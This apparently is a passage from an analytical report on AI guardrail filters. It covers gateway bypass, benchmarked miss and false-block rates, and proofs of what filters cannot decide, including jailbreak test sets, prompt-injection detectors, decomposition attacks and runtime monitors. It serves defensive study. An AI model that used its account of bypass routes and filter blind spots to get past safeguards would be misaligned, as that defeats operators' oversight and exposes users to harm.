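Suppose, again for illustration, that one request in a thousand is forbidden. Failing closed is then worthwhile only if one forbidden request does more harm than 999 wrongful refusals. Rude language probably doesn't do that much harm in an internal tool, but it might in a children's service. If the broken check masks personal data, and one request in twenty contains some, the threshold falls to 19 wrongful refusals. It therefore makes sense to choose whether to fail open or closed separately for each check. Hadrian allows different settings for input and output, and for errors and timeouts.

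Failing closed rejects more requests as the operator adds checks. If each of four checks is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are available at once only 99.6% of the time. In a service with 100,000 requests a day, about 400 would fail for this reason alone. Failing open can also delay users, because the gateway may wait the full five seconds for a verdict before it lets the request through.

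Pattern checks that run inside the gateway don't depend on an outside service, so an operator can keep them running while the classifiers are down. None of these settings helps if the gateway itself fails. All forty of the bank's applications then lose access to their models at once, so operators usually run several copies of the gateway.

### Calls that skip the gateway

A gateway checks only the requests that applications send to it. If a developer at the bank has a key from the model's supplier, their program can call the supplier's address directly and get an unfiltered answer. This can happen by accident, for example if the developer copies the supplier's sample code and never changes the supplier's address in it.

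If a share b of forbidden requests takes the direct route, and the filter misses a share m of the rest, then

overall miss rate = b + (1 − b)m.

If 5% of forbidden requests bypassed the gateway through direct calls and the filter missed 10% of the rest (m = 10%), the overall miss rate would be 14.5%. Halving m would lower the overall rate to 9.75%, and direct calls would then account for more than half of the misses.

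SCC DigitalHub, the documentation for a data and AI platform, warns that callers can skip checks built into an application by going straight to the AI service. It recommends a proxy for operators who need enforcement "that cannot be bypassed". A proxy provides this only if the organisation sets up the network and the keys around it so that every access must pass the check, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation.

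The bank can store the suppliers' keys only in the gateway and give each application a key that works only there. It can set its firewall to block connections to known model suppliers from any of its machines except the gateway. Some suppliers also let a customer restrict a key to certain network addresses, so that a stolen key doesn't work from anywhere else. Of the three measures, only the firewall stops a developer who opens a new account with a personal credit card, and it has no effect on a phone that uses the mobile network.

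When the filter belongs to the cloud service, the customer can use access rules to block calls that bypass it. Sonrai Security's *Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations* describes how anyone with direct access to a Bedrock model could once call it without any guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) announced a condition that customers can add to a user's permissions. The service then rejects any model call that does not specify the required guardrail. The customer has to add the condition to every relevant permission, including very broad ones. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes an automatic check that fails policies without the condition, including those that allow a user to do everything in the account.

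In April 2026 AWS made a simpler method generally available. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), a central security team can choose one guardrail, and the service applies it to every model call across the organisation. Developers no longer have to add it themselves. Departments and individual applications can also add their own rules. The guardrail covers only calls to Bedrock, however. If one of the bank's teams signs a contract with another supplier, that team's requests to the supplier go out unfiltered unless the team uses the gateway or the firewall stops them.

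## 2025 and 2026: measured misses and wrongful blocks

Even when a company sends every request through one filter, its protection depends on how often the filter misses forbidden text and blocks permitted text. Since 2025, several teams have run competing filters on the same prompts and counted both kinds of error. Error rates vary widely between filters, and the same filter can do well in one test and badly in another.

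### Three cloud platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters built into three large cloud platforms, in tests completed before 10 March 2025. The team used the same language model on all three and switched on every safety filter at its strictest setting. It sent 1,000 harmless prompts, including maths problems, general-knowledge questions and requests to review Python code. It also sent 123 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of prompts written to get past safeguards, choosing only ones that had worked before. The table shows the results for the input filters.

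| Platform | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 58 of 123 (47%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Platform 2 | 11 of 123 (9%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| Platform 3 | 9 of 123 (7%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

Elsewhere Unit 42 puts Platform 1's misses at 51, but on either count it missed far more harmful prompts than the others. Platforms 2 and 3 caught almost the same number of harmful prompts, yet Platform 3 blocked about twenty times as many harmless ones. Of its 131 wrongful blocks, 95 were maths questions and 25 were code reviews, so at this setting it would be poorly suited to homework help. A looser setting would presumably have blocked fewer harmless prompts but missed more harmful ones.

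The team then switched off the input filters to test the output filters. The model refused 109 of the 123 harmful prompts, which left 14 for each output filter to catch. The three filters caught 9, 13 and 8. On Platform 3, the model and the filter together stopped 117 of the 123 prompts (95%), but the filter caught only 8 of the 14 left to it (57%). A buyer who saw only the combined figure would credit the filter with refusals that came from the model's training.

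Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that protect AI systems and so benefits from a finding that the platforms' own filters have gaps. The company did not name the platforms, which makes favouritism less of a concern but prevents anyone from using the results to choose a supplier.

### Harms that a filter does not cover

Kuamr and colleagues named the products they tested. They compared five open-source filters, five commercial ones, and twelve setups in which a general-purpose LLM judged the text, using five sets of attacks and five sets of mostly ordinary prompts. They report an F1 score for each set instead of the two error rates. If a set contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, and the filter judges a share r of them correctly, then

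F1 = 2r / (1 + r), so r = F1 / (2 − F1).

The next table uses this formula to convert their scores for four commercial filters, assuming each set contains only harmful or only harmless prompts. SAGE is a set of harmful prompts. PHTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and Awesome ChatGPT Prompts is a public collection of everyday prompts.

| Filter | SAGE: missed | PHTest: wrongly blocked | Awesome ChatGPT Prompts: wrongly blocked |
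|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 99.5% | 0% | 1% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 14% | 12% | 94% |
| OpenAI moderation | 28% | 19% | 0.4% |
| Enkrypt AI | 18% | 15% | 1% |

Enkrypt AI's filter performs well overall, but all five researchers work for Enkrypt AI and had also helped create SAGE. On a set of long prompts the team wrote for this study, the company's filter scored a perfect 1.000, and the next best scored 0.840. The results may be accurate, but a test written by a competitor would be more convincing.

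Amazon's 94% seems to come from a mismatch between the filter and the data. Many prompts in that collection begin by telling ChatGPT how to behave, and a filter meant to catch attempts to override a model's instructions could easily flag those prompts.

Microsoft's filter missed nearly everything in SAGE, and an independent test suggests why. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells filters, and the UK AI Security Institute supported the project with a grant. Their main test of input filters used 1,100 harmful prompts (100 in each of 11 categories) and 300 harmless ones. They left out borderline cases and ran nearly every system five times.

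| System | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba), strict setting | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose LLM from OpenAI | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 25.9% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 29.6% | 2.0% |
| Microsoft Azure, one run only | 47.1% | 1.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 81.7% | 0.0% |

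Microsoft's filter covers only four kinds of harm. In this test it caught 93% of the sexual content and 90% of both the hate speech and the self-harm prompts, but only 7% of the prompts about cybercrime and 13% of those about invading privacy. The overall miss rate of 47.1% therefore depends heavily on how many of the 11 categories the filter was built to cover. An operator worried about fraud or hacking needs another check, but this filter might be adequate for a teenagers' forum.

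Results also depend on a model's settings and instructions. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial", which counts as harmful only in the strict setting. Its miss rate rises from 5.1% in that setting to 17.7% in the looser one. Waibl and colleagues gave all the general-purpose LLMs the same short instruction, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged ten percentage points more prompts correctly with a longer one.

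### Easy and difficult harmless prompts

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, OpenAI's filter wrongly blocked about 0.4% of everyday prompts and 19% of harmless prompts chosen because they looked harmful. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless prompts were tested.

Studies report different rates of wrongful blocking for the same filter because they use different test prompts. Waibl and colleagues used only clearly harmless prompts, and the smallest version of Qwen3Guard blocked 0.7% of them. In *Exstill* (2026), the makers of another filter compared it with four public ones. Qwen3Guard models, including the smallest version, and one other filter wrongly flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of harmless content, while the makers' own filter flagged 9.8%. PolyGuard blocked 0.3% of the harmless prompts in *BELLS-O* but 9.1% in *TRACE* (2026), a test built around models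 that reason at length before answering.

ShieldGemma's results are especially hard to reconcile. In *BELLS-O*, it missed more than four-fifths of the harmful prompts and blocked no harmless ones. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), it blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions and 1.3% of legitimate ones. Yet in *TRACE*, the ShieldGemma models blocked safe text far more often than they missed unsafe text. ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a text breaks a stated policy, so its score depends partly on the policy and threshold the tester chooses, which may explain some of the disagreement.

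### Plain patterns

*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) is the first comparison here to include a plain list of words or regular expressions. It tested 75 hand-written patterns for detecting prompt injection, which is text that tries to replace a model's instructions with someone else's. Of the cases the patterns flagged, 99.2% were attacks, but they found only 14.1% of the attacks. Each pattern described something very specific, so the set rarely raised a false alarm but missed most attacks.

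Corll's own filter, a simple trained classifier that scores short runs of characters, missed 4% of the attacks in a test of 524 prompts. The published percentages fit a test set of 248 attacks and 276 harmless prompts, with 31 of the harmless prompts (about 11%) wrongly flagged. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small language model, missed 56% of the same attacks and wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless prompts. The patterns seem to have been tested on different data, so the comparison with them is only approximate, but that difference can't easily explain why they found 14% of attacks and Corll's classifier found 96%.

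Broader patterns can flag too many harmless cases. In *StepShield* (2026), a pattern-based check on agents' actions caught 86% of the harmful cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones.

Keyword counts also distort research when people use them to measure harm. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) gives the example of a model that replies, "I cannot address that request", and adds that the information would be harmful and illegal. A keyword score rates this refusal at 30 because it contains "harm", "illegal" and "address". A dangerous answer with none of the listed words scores 0. A researcher who relied on the score could conclude that a model had become safer when it had stopped refusing.

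### Why most blocks are wrong when harm is rare

Comparative tests usually contain a large share of harmful prompts, because researchers need enough of them to measure misses. Real services receive far fewer. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter then makes

1,000 × 0.9 = 900 correct blocks;

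999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 wrongful blocks.

Only 900 of the 10,890 blocks, or about 8%, are correct. The filter correctly allows 99% of harmless prompts, but there are 999 times as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, so the 1% it wrongly blocks outnumber all the harmful prompts.

Let p be the share of prompts that are harmful, d the share of those that the filter catches, and f its false-positive rate. Then

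share of blocks that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Raising d barely increases the share of blocks that are correct. If the filter in the example caught every harmful prompt, that share would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 47%. When harm is rare, at least half the blocks are correct only if f is no greater than about pd, or 0.09% in this example.

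The next table applies the formula to the error rates from Unit 42's test, again with 1,000 harmful prompts in a million. Real prompts would differ from the ones in the test, so the figures are only illustrative.

| Platform | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 528 | 999 | 35% |
| Platform 2 | 911 | 5,994 | 13% |
| Platform 3 | 927 | 130,869 | 0.7% |

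Platform 1 missed more harmful prompts than any other platform, but it has the highest share of correct blocks, at 35%. An operator who judged filters only by complaints from wrongly blocked users would choose it, even though it misses nearly half the harmful prompts. The 35% is very uncertain because it depends on a single wrongly blocked prompt out of 1,000. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.56%, which would reduce the share to about 9%.

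The same problem affects the best results in *BELLS-O*. Qwen3Guard blocked none of the 300 harmless prompts, but the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0% to 1.3%. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, anywhere from about 7% to 100% of its blocks could therefore be correct. By the same method, a test would need about 3,800 harmless prompts, with none blocked, to bring the interval's upper end down to 0.1%.

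The 99.2% precision of Corll's patterns also depends on what share of the prompts are attacks. If half the prompts in that test were attacks, the patterns wrongly flagged about 0.11% of the harmless ones. If only one prompt in a thousand were an attack, their precision would fall to about 11%.

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, can be high even when a detector misses everything it is meant to catch. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public challenge in which 0.8% of the attempts fully succeeded in one phase and 0.3% in the next. A detector meant to flag full successes would be more than 99% accurate in both phases if it never flagged anything.

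The harm from wrongful blocks depends on what happens after a prompt is flagged. If the filter in the first example sends its 10,890 flagged prompts to a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks err independently, the second check will flag about 810 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. Nearly nine in ten blocks would then be correct, but the combined system would miss 19% of the harmful prompts instead of 10%. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because harmless prompts flagged by one filter are more likely than average to be flagged by another.

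### How wrongful blocks add up

Many systems do the reverse and block a request if any one of several checks flags it. The earlier formula for a word list and a classifier extends to n independent checks that each wrongly block a share f of permitted requests, with a combined rate of

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Five checks that each wrongly block 1% of permitted requests therefore block 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of them in total. In the service with a million prompts, wrongful blocks would rise from 9,990 to about 49,000.

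If the checks are not independent, the total can range from 1%, if all five wrongly block the same requests, to 5%, if no two ever do. Adding a second hate speech filter may raise the total only slightly, because both filters tend to wrongly block the same sentences. A personal data filter is likely to err on different requests, so nearly all of its wrongful blocks add to the total.

The same arithmetic applies when one filter checks many messages. If it wrongly blocks 1% of permitted messages and its errors are independent, a user who sends 20 permitted messages has about an 18% chance of being blocked at least once.

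*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this accumulation for agents. Some agents run each piece of text they retrieve, such as an email or a bank record, through a prompt-injection detector before the model reads it. Liu collected 339 harmless pieces of text from 97 tasks, about 3.5 per task, and counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of them. The last column gives a rough estimate of how many tasks would be stopped if the errors were independent.

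| Detector | Texts wrongly flagged | Tasks stopped | Estimate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 12% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 74% |

The estimate is close for the two ProtectAI detectors and too high for the others, whose errors cluster in certain tasks. On a second set of tasks, from simulated customer service, ProtectAI v1 flagged 5.1% of the texts but stopped only 6.8% of the tasks, compared with an estimate of 11%. Clustering reduces the number of tasks that fail, but the same kinds of task fail repeatedly. For example, PIGuard flagged a confirmation that a password had been updated, so an agent using that detector could struggle to change any customer's password.

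Some detectors avoided the problem, including the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2, which flagged none of the harmless texts in either set. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught about 61% of the attacks in each set.

### What the tests leave out

A filter can do well in a test because it was trained on very similar material. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a public collection of prompt injections. When Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in the tasks described above. In *BELLS-O*, PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. Liu found that a detector's rank by attacks caught in one collection was a poor guide to its rank in another, although a detector that raised many false alarms on one set of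 agent tasks usually did so on the other.

Test data written by a language model can favour related models. Waibl and colleagues generated some of their prompts with a version of a Mistral model, and another Mistral model caught 97% of the harmful ones. When a different model reworded the generated prompts, the second Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while other systems' scores barely changed.

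Tests still cover few languages. *Exstill* reports results on 72,229 texts, of which 32,519 are in English and the rest are in French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese, so the results offer little guidance to a company that serves customers in Hindi or Arabic. The results also somewhat overstate the filters' performance. The researchers scored each set of texts twice, counting "controversial" labels first as unsafe and then as safe, and kept the better score, whereas an operator has to choose one rule in advance.

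Unit 42's harmful prompts were all single messages, and *BELLS-O* also leaves out attacks that run over several turns. The same sentence can need different treatment depending on what came before it. "How much would be fatal?" is an ordinary question if the user has just said their dog ate chocolate, but it is alarming if they have been describing a quarrel with a neighbour. Single-message tests do not measure how well a filter distinguishes these cases.

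Most of these tests also omit models' reasoning. PolyGuard made relatively few errors on prompts, but in *TRACE* its F1 score was only 15% on reasoning and 30% on final answers.

People who adapt to a particular filter get more past it than a fixed set of test prompts suggests.

An operator can fill some of these gaps with its own traffic. It can read a random sample of blocked prompts to estimate what share were wrongly blocked, and the sample should contain plenty of such errors. Misses are much harder to count because they are rare among the prompts that pass. In the example with a million prompts, the filter passes 989,110, of which only 100 are harmful. A reviewer would have to read about 9,900 passed prompts, on average, to find one miss.

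## What a filter can decide exactly: proofs from 2023 to 2026

Only a proof can establish that a filter will never make a mistake, because tests can only estimate its error rate. The proof is easy for a ban on fixed phrases, which a filter can enforce without any false positives or false negatives, as Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They also prove that for many rules about what a text means or does, no filter can avoid both kinds of error. Their report is a first-version preprint, but its main results follow in a few lines from theorems that Gödel, Turing and Rice published between 1931 and 1953, so the results are unlikely to contain a serious error.

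### A filter for one word

An operator who bans the word "cocoa" can enforce the ban with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one character at a time and changes state according to a table. For "cocoa" it needs six states, numbered 0 to 5. The state number is the length of the longest opening part of "cocoa" that matches the end of the text read so far. In state 3, for example, the last three characters were "coc".

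| Current state | Next is "c" | Next is "o" | Next is "a" | Next is anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 ("c") | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 ("co") | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 ("coc") | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 ("coco") | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 (found) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The filter blocks the text if the automaton finishes in state 5. In the string "cococoa", the automaton is in state 4 after four letters. An "a" would complete the match, but the next letter is "c". The automaton goes back to state 3, because the last three letters, "coc", may be the start of another match. It then reads "o" and "a" and reaches state 5. A filter that started again from the third "c" would have matched only "co" when the "a" arrived, and would miss the word.

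Every entry in the table keeps the state number correct after one more character, so the number is correct for texts of any length. The automaton looks up one entry per character, so it needs |w| steps for a text w of |w| characters. The state number is also the number of characters that a streaming chatbot has to hold back at any moment, three in state 3 and none in state 0.

The same method works for any finite list of phrases and for any true regular expression. It can also use some context, for example by blocking "Paris" unless "Texas" immediately follows. A finite automaton cannot check whether brackets are correctly nested, because it cannot count without limit, but an ordinary program can check this exactly.

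A filter of this kind perfectly enforces only the rule as written, which may not closely match what the operator wants to prevent. OpenAI's block on Brian Hood's name is an example.

### When a perfect filter exists

Amer and colleagues go on to establish which rules allow a perfect filter. Let B be the set of forbidden texts. Let M(x, s) be the text that the model writes for the prompt x when the seed s fixes its random choices. The output filter, G, reads the prompt and the text and always returns a verdict:

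G(x, w) = 1, if it blocks w;

G(x, w) = 0, if it passes w.

A filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. A rule is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text, whether the rule forbids it, in a finite number of steps, however large.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the model can produce every finite text, each for at least one prompt and seed. Under that assumption,

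an exact filter exists if and only if B is decidable.

One half of the proof is immediate, since an algorithm that decides B can serve as the filter. For the other half, suppose an exact filter exists. It is reliable only for texts that the model can produce from the given prompt, so checking whether a text w is forbidden first requires a prompt that can produce w. A program can find one by running the model on every combination of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until w comes out. The search must end, because the model can produce every text. The program then runs the filter on that prompt and w to determine whether w is in B. This procedure is far too slow to be practical, but it always finishes, so B is decidable.

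If B is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many in the procedure above, someone could list the misjudged texts in a table and reverse the verdict on each. The corrected procedure would then decide B, which is impossible. So a filter with no false negatives must have infinitely many false positives, and a filter with no false positives must miss infinitely many forbidden texts.

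The theorem covers any filter that runs on a computer, including one that is itself an LLM. If B is undecidable, every filter that makes random choices and always reaches a verdict will still be wrong at least half the time on some text.

They also prove that if infinitely many texts are forbidden, no algorithm can take the code of an arbitrary filter and determine whether it ever misses a forbidden text. This holds even for the ban on "cocoa", because infinitely many texts contain the word. An auditor can still prove that a particular filter is correct, as with the table above, but no tool can determine this for every filter a supplier might submit.

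### Rules about what a program does

An operator may want to block any program written by an LLM that would send an email when run. Suppose the LLM writes a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and sends an email as soon as it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. To judge the program correctly, a filter must block it if the conjecture is false and allow it if the conjecture is true.

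The general proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose a checker, C, could do it. Someone could then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses C to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text. D runs forever if C's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of C's answer, so C is wrong about D.

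A perfect filter for the email rule would solve the halting problem. For any program e, let f(e) be a new program that first runs e on its own text, without taking any outside action, and then sends an email. The new program reaches the email only if e finishes, so

e finishes if and only if f(e) is forbidden.

Anyone with the filter could therefore find out whether e finishes by running it on f(e). Amer and colleagues prove the same for every rule that judges programs only by the actions they take, provided the rule forbids some programs and permits others. This is a version of Rice's 1953 theorem. Their result assumes less than Theorem 1, because the model only has to be able to write the programs f(e).

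Running a program can confirm that it breaks a rule against sending email, because the email eventually goes out. Running it cannot always confirm that it follows the rule, because a program that has sent nothing after an hour may send an email in the next minute. Amer and colleagues use this difference to derive a limit on models. If a model writes only programs that never send email, there must be infinitely many other such programs that it cannot write. A developer who trained the model to follow the rule instead of using a filter would still face a version of the problem.

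Narrower rules can be decidable. A filter can exactly enforce a ban on programs that send an email within their first million steps by running each program for a million steps. The operator can also restrict the model to programs whose text lets the filter compute a limit on their running time. Restricting only the format of the programs does not help if the format still allows any computation.

### Form and meaning

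Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already applied Rice's theorem to filters in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They distinguish rules about form, such as a ban on listed slurs, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activities. A filter can check the first kind by searching for a pattern. They argue that no general method can reliably check the second kind when the text describes a program.

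The conference version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), goes further and concludes that whether to censor any text by its meaning is undecidable. This conclusion is broader than the theorem behind it, which covers only descriptions of programs. The results collected by Amer and colleagues are more mixed and include some rules about meaning that are decidable.

| The rule forbids | Can an algorithm decide it for every text? |
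|---|---|
| Texts that contain a listed phrase | Yes |
| Texts with incorrectly nested brackets | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic that use addition but not multiplication | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic that use both | No |
| Programs that send an email within a million steps | Yes |
| Programs that ever send an email | No |
| Messages that lead a perfect follower of instructions to send an email | No |

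The fourth row follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The last row concerns an imaginary reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues stress that this last result is not about persuading people, who do not follow instructions that way.

None of the rows covers hate speech, harassment or most of the other categories in a content policy. The theorems require a definite set of forbidden texts, and a policy about hatred does not define one until somebody settles the borderline cases. OpenAI's labellers had difficulty with such cases because they disagreed about the rule, and no theorem about algorithms explains or resolves that disagreement.

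Glukhov and colleagues add a second theorem that does not depend on programs running forever. It applies to outputs of limited length, and it treats a text as forbidden if the person receiving it could recover forbidden content from it, whatever the text looks like. It also assumes that the model can follow any instruction about how to present its answer. If Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length n, and P is the set of permitted ones, then

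P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ.

A consistent rule has to forbid everything or permit everything, because the filter cannot determine what a particular reader can recover from a particular text. Much of this conclusion comes from the definition of a forbidden text. The theorem does not apply if an operator fixes the set of forbidden strings in advance, as Amer and colleagues do, but that operator gives up on controlling what readers recover. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that existing models may not follow instructions well enough to meet the theorem's assumption, and that the theorem does not apply in this strict form to a filter that reads the prompt along with the answer.

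### Harmless pieces, forbidden whole

A filter that classifies every individual text correctly can still fail to enforce a rule about several texts together. Suppose a bank's internal assistant may say which team an employee works in and may give each team's average salary, but may not reveal what any one person earns. If Maria Nowak is the only member of her team, the two permitted answers together reveal her salary. A filter that checks each answer separately would correctly pass both.

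Glukhov and colleagues describe the general case as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where w is the forbidden whole, the e's are permitted pieces and S is the way they fit together. A filter that receives one piece at a time has no information about S or about the other pieces. This limit applies to rules about form as much as to rules about meaning, and it does not depend on undecidability. A user can also supply the structure deliberately, so Glukhov and colleagues treat the problem as one of computer security, where controls on who may obtain which information can supplement a check on the words.

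The argument is weaker than it may seem, because S can contain most of the information. A model that outputs single letters provides the pieces of every possible text, but a person would already have to know what a forbidden text said to assemble it from them. The danger is greatest when the pieces are hard to get and easy to combine. Glukhov and colleagues say that the practical risk must be assessed case by case.

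An operator could in principle remove the problem by allowing only questions and answers from a fixed, approved list and checking every combination in advance. But the number of combinations grows so fast that this would be impractical for all but the smallest lists, and the resulting system would be more like a lookup table than a chatbot.

### Filters with limited time

Decidability places no limit on computing time, but a real filter has to decide within a second or so. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies filters that have less computing time than the model they protect.

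Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set number of steps to solve, and using many computers at once does not shorten the work much. Cryptographers have proposed several such puzzles and believe they are secure, but nobody has proved it.

Take any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough not to repeat a few prompts over and over. If time-lock puzzles exist, then there is also a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no input filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. Write d for the share of the harmful prompts that the filter blocks and f for the share of the harmless ones. The theorem means that

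d ≈ f

for every such filter. One that wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless prompts catches about 1% of the harmful ones, and the only way to catch them all is to block nearly everything.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, which is much weaker than a claim about every model, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They respond that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real losses before, as in 2016, when someone exploited a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts and took more than 60 million dollars. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it is not evidence that any deployed model resembles the constructed one. The theorem does rule out an efficient filter that is guaranteed to work for all models, including those whose workings the filter's maker cannot inspect.

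The main theorem also does not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, so it does not cover an operator who runs the same LLM twice, once to check the question and once to answer it. Ball and colleagues prove two further versions that cover stronger filters, up to any that run in polynomial time (the usual mathematical standard for an efficient algorithm). These versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they make the much more pessimistic assumption that the model itself cooperates with the malicious user.

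For output filters, Ball and colleagues prove that, given any model, there can be a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more time than the model. The theorem concerns harm that is difficult to recognise from the text, such as a business plan that quietly leads a company to exclude certain customers. Where harm is easy to recognise, as they note, an output filter is easy to build, so the theorem does not rule out a ban on "cocoa" or a search for card numbers. They prove a similar result for filters that rewrite prompts before passing them on, with a further assumption about watermarks that survive editing.

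The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), drops the earlier title's claim about intelligence and judgement. It concludes that filters outside a model cannot make it safe and that auditors should have access to its internals. The first conclusion is fair if it means that external filters cannot guarantee safety for every model. The second is reasonable, but the theorems do not establish that access to the internals would be enough.

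### Average error and bounded length

These proofs do not show that filters are ineffective. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a related proof. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) summarises it as showing that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats them. That summary cannot be true of a rule like the ban on "cocoa", because the automaton blocks the word whatever the prompt was. For broader rules, the existence of such a prompt does not show how hard it is to find or how often ordinary users would come across one. The institute presents the paper as support for monitoring AI systems continuously and updating their protection.

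Amer and colleagues state that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. A filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still almost never make a mistake in use, if those texts are rare enough. For example, if the first such text has a probability of 1 in 2,000, the second 1 in 4,000, the third 1 in 8,000 and so on, the filter errs on one text in 1,000.

They also prove that low error is always possible in principle. For any small positive number δ, there is a finite set of texts, U, that contains the model's output with a probability above 1 − δ. A filter that passes the permitted texts in U and blocks everything else has no false negatives, and it blocks a permitted text with a probability below δ. The proof shows that such a filter exists for every rule, even an undecidable one, but not how to build it. Somebody would still have to judge every text in U correctly, and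 for an undecidable rule no algorithm can do that for every possible U. The error rates of real filters therefore have to be measured, as in the previous section.

A low average does not protect against people who search for the filter's mistakes. Suppose a share α of uses come from such people, they succeed with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least

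ασλ.

If one use in 10,000 is hostile, half of the hostile uses succeed and each success costs £20,000 (invented figures), the average loss is at least £1 per use, however rarely the filter errs on ordinary traffic. This also applies to imperfect filters for decidable rules.

Theorem 1 does not apply to real models, because they stop after a maximum number of tokens and so cannot produce every finite text. With a limit, the set of possible outputs is finite, so an exact filter always exists, even if it is only a complete list of the forbidden outputs. But a model that chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities can write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could compile or store such a list for a typical rule about meaning.

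For an undecidable rule, there is also no general method that takes the maximum length n and produces the exact filter for it. If there were, anyone could decide whether a text w was forbidden by producing the filter for n = |w| and running it on w. A particular system could still have an exact filter that is practical to run. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers, which have limited memory, but point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the practical problem is also hard.

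Amer and colleagues warn people who write rules that checking the text may not be enough to ensure a system never outputs a kind of content defined by its meaning or effects. They recommend stating which errors are tolerable, at what rate, for what use and against what kind of adversary. They also object to treating wrongful blocks as harmless, since a blocked text might be a warning or a remedy that somebody needed. Their theorem cannot show how often that happens, but it does mean that any filter that catches every violation of an undecidable rule must also block some permitted texts.

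### An exact monitor for named actions

The email rule defeats every filter that reads a program in advance, but a much simpler control can enforce it while the program runs. Amer and colleagues call this control a monitor. It observes each action that the program is about to take and can stop the program first. Let H be the set of banned actions, which here contains only "send an email". Before each action a, the monitor applies one test:

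stop the program, if a is in H;

let the action go ahead, otherwise.

This monitor is exact, because it stops every program that would send an email and no others. It needs no number theory to handle the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture. If the program finds an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, the monitor stops it just before it sends the email. Otherwise, the monitor never intervenes. It only has to recognise the program's next action, rather than predict everything the program will do, as a filter must.

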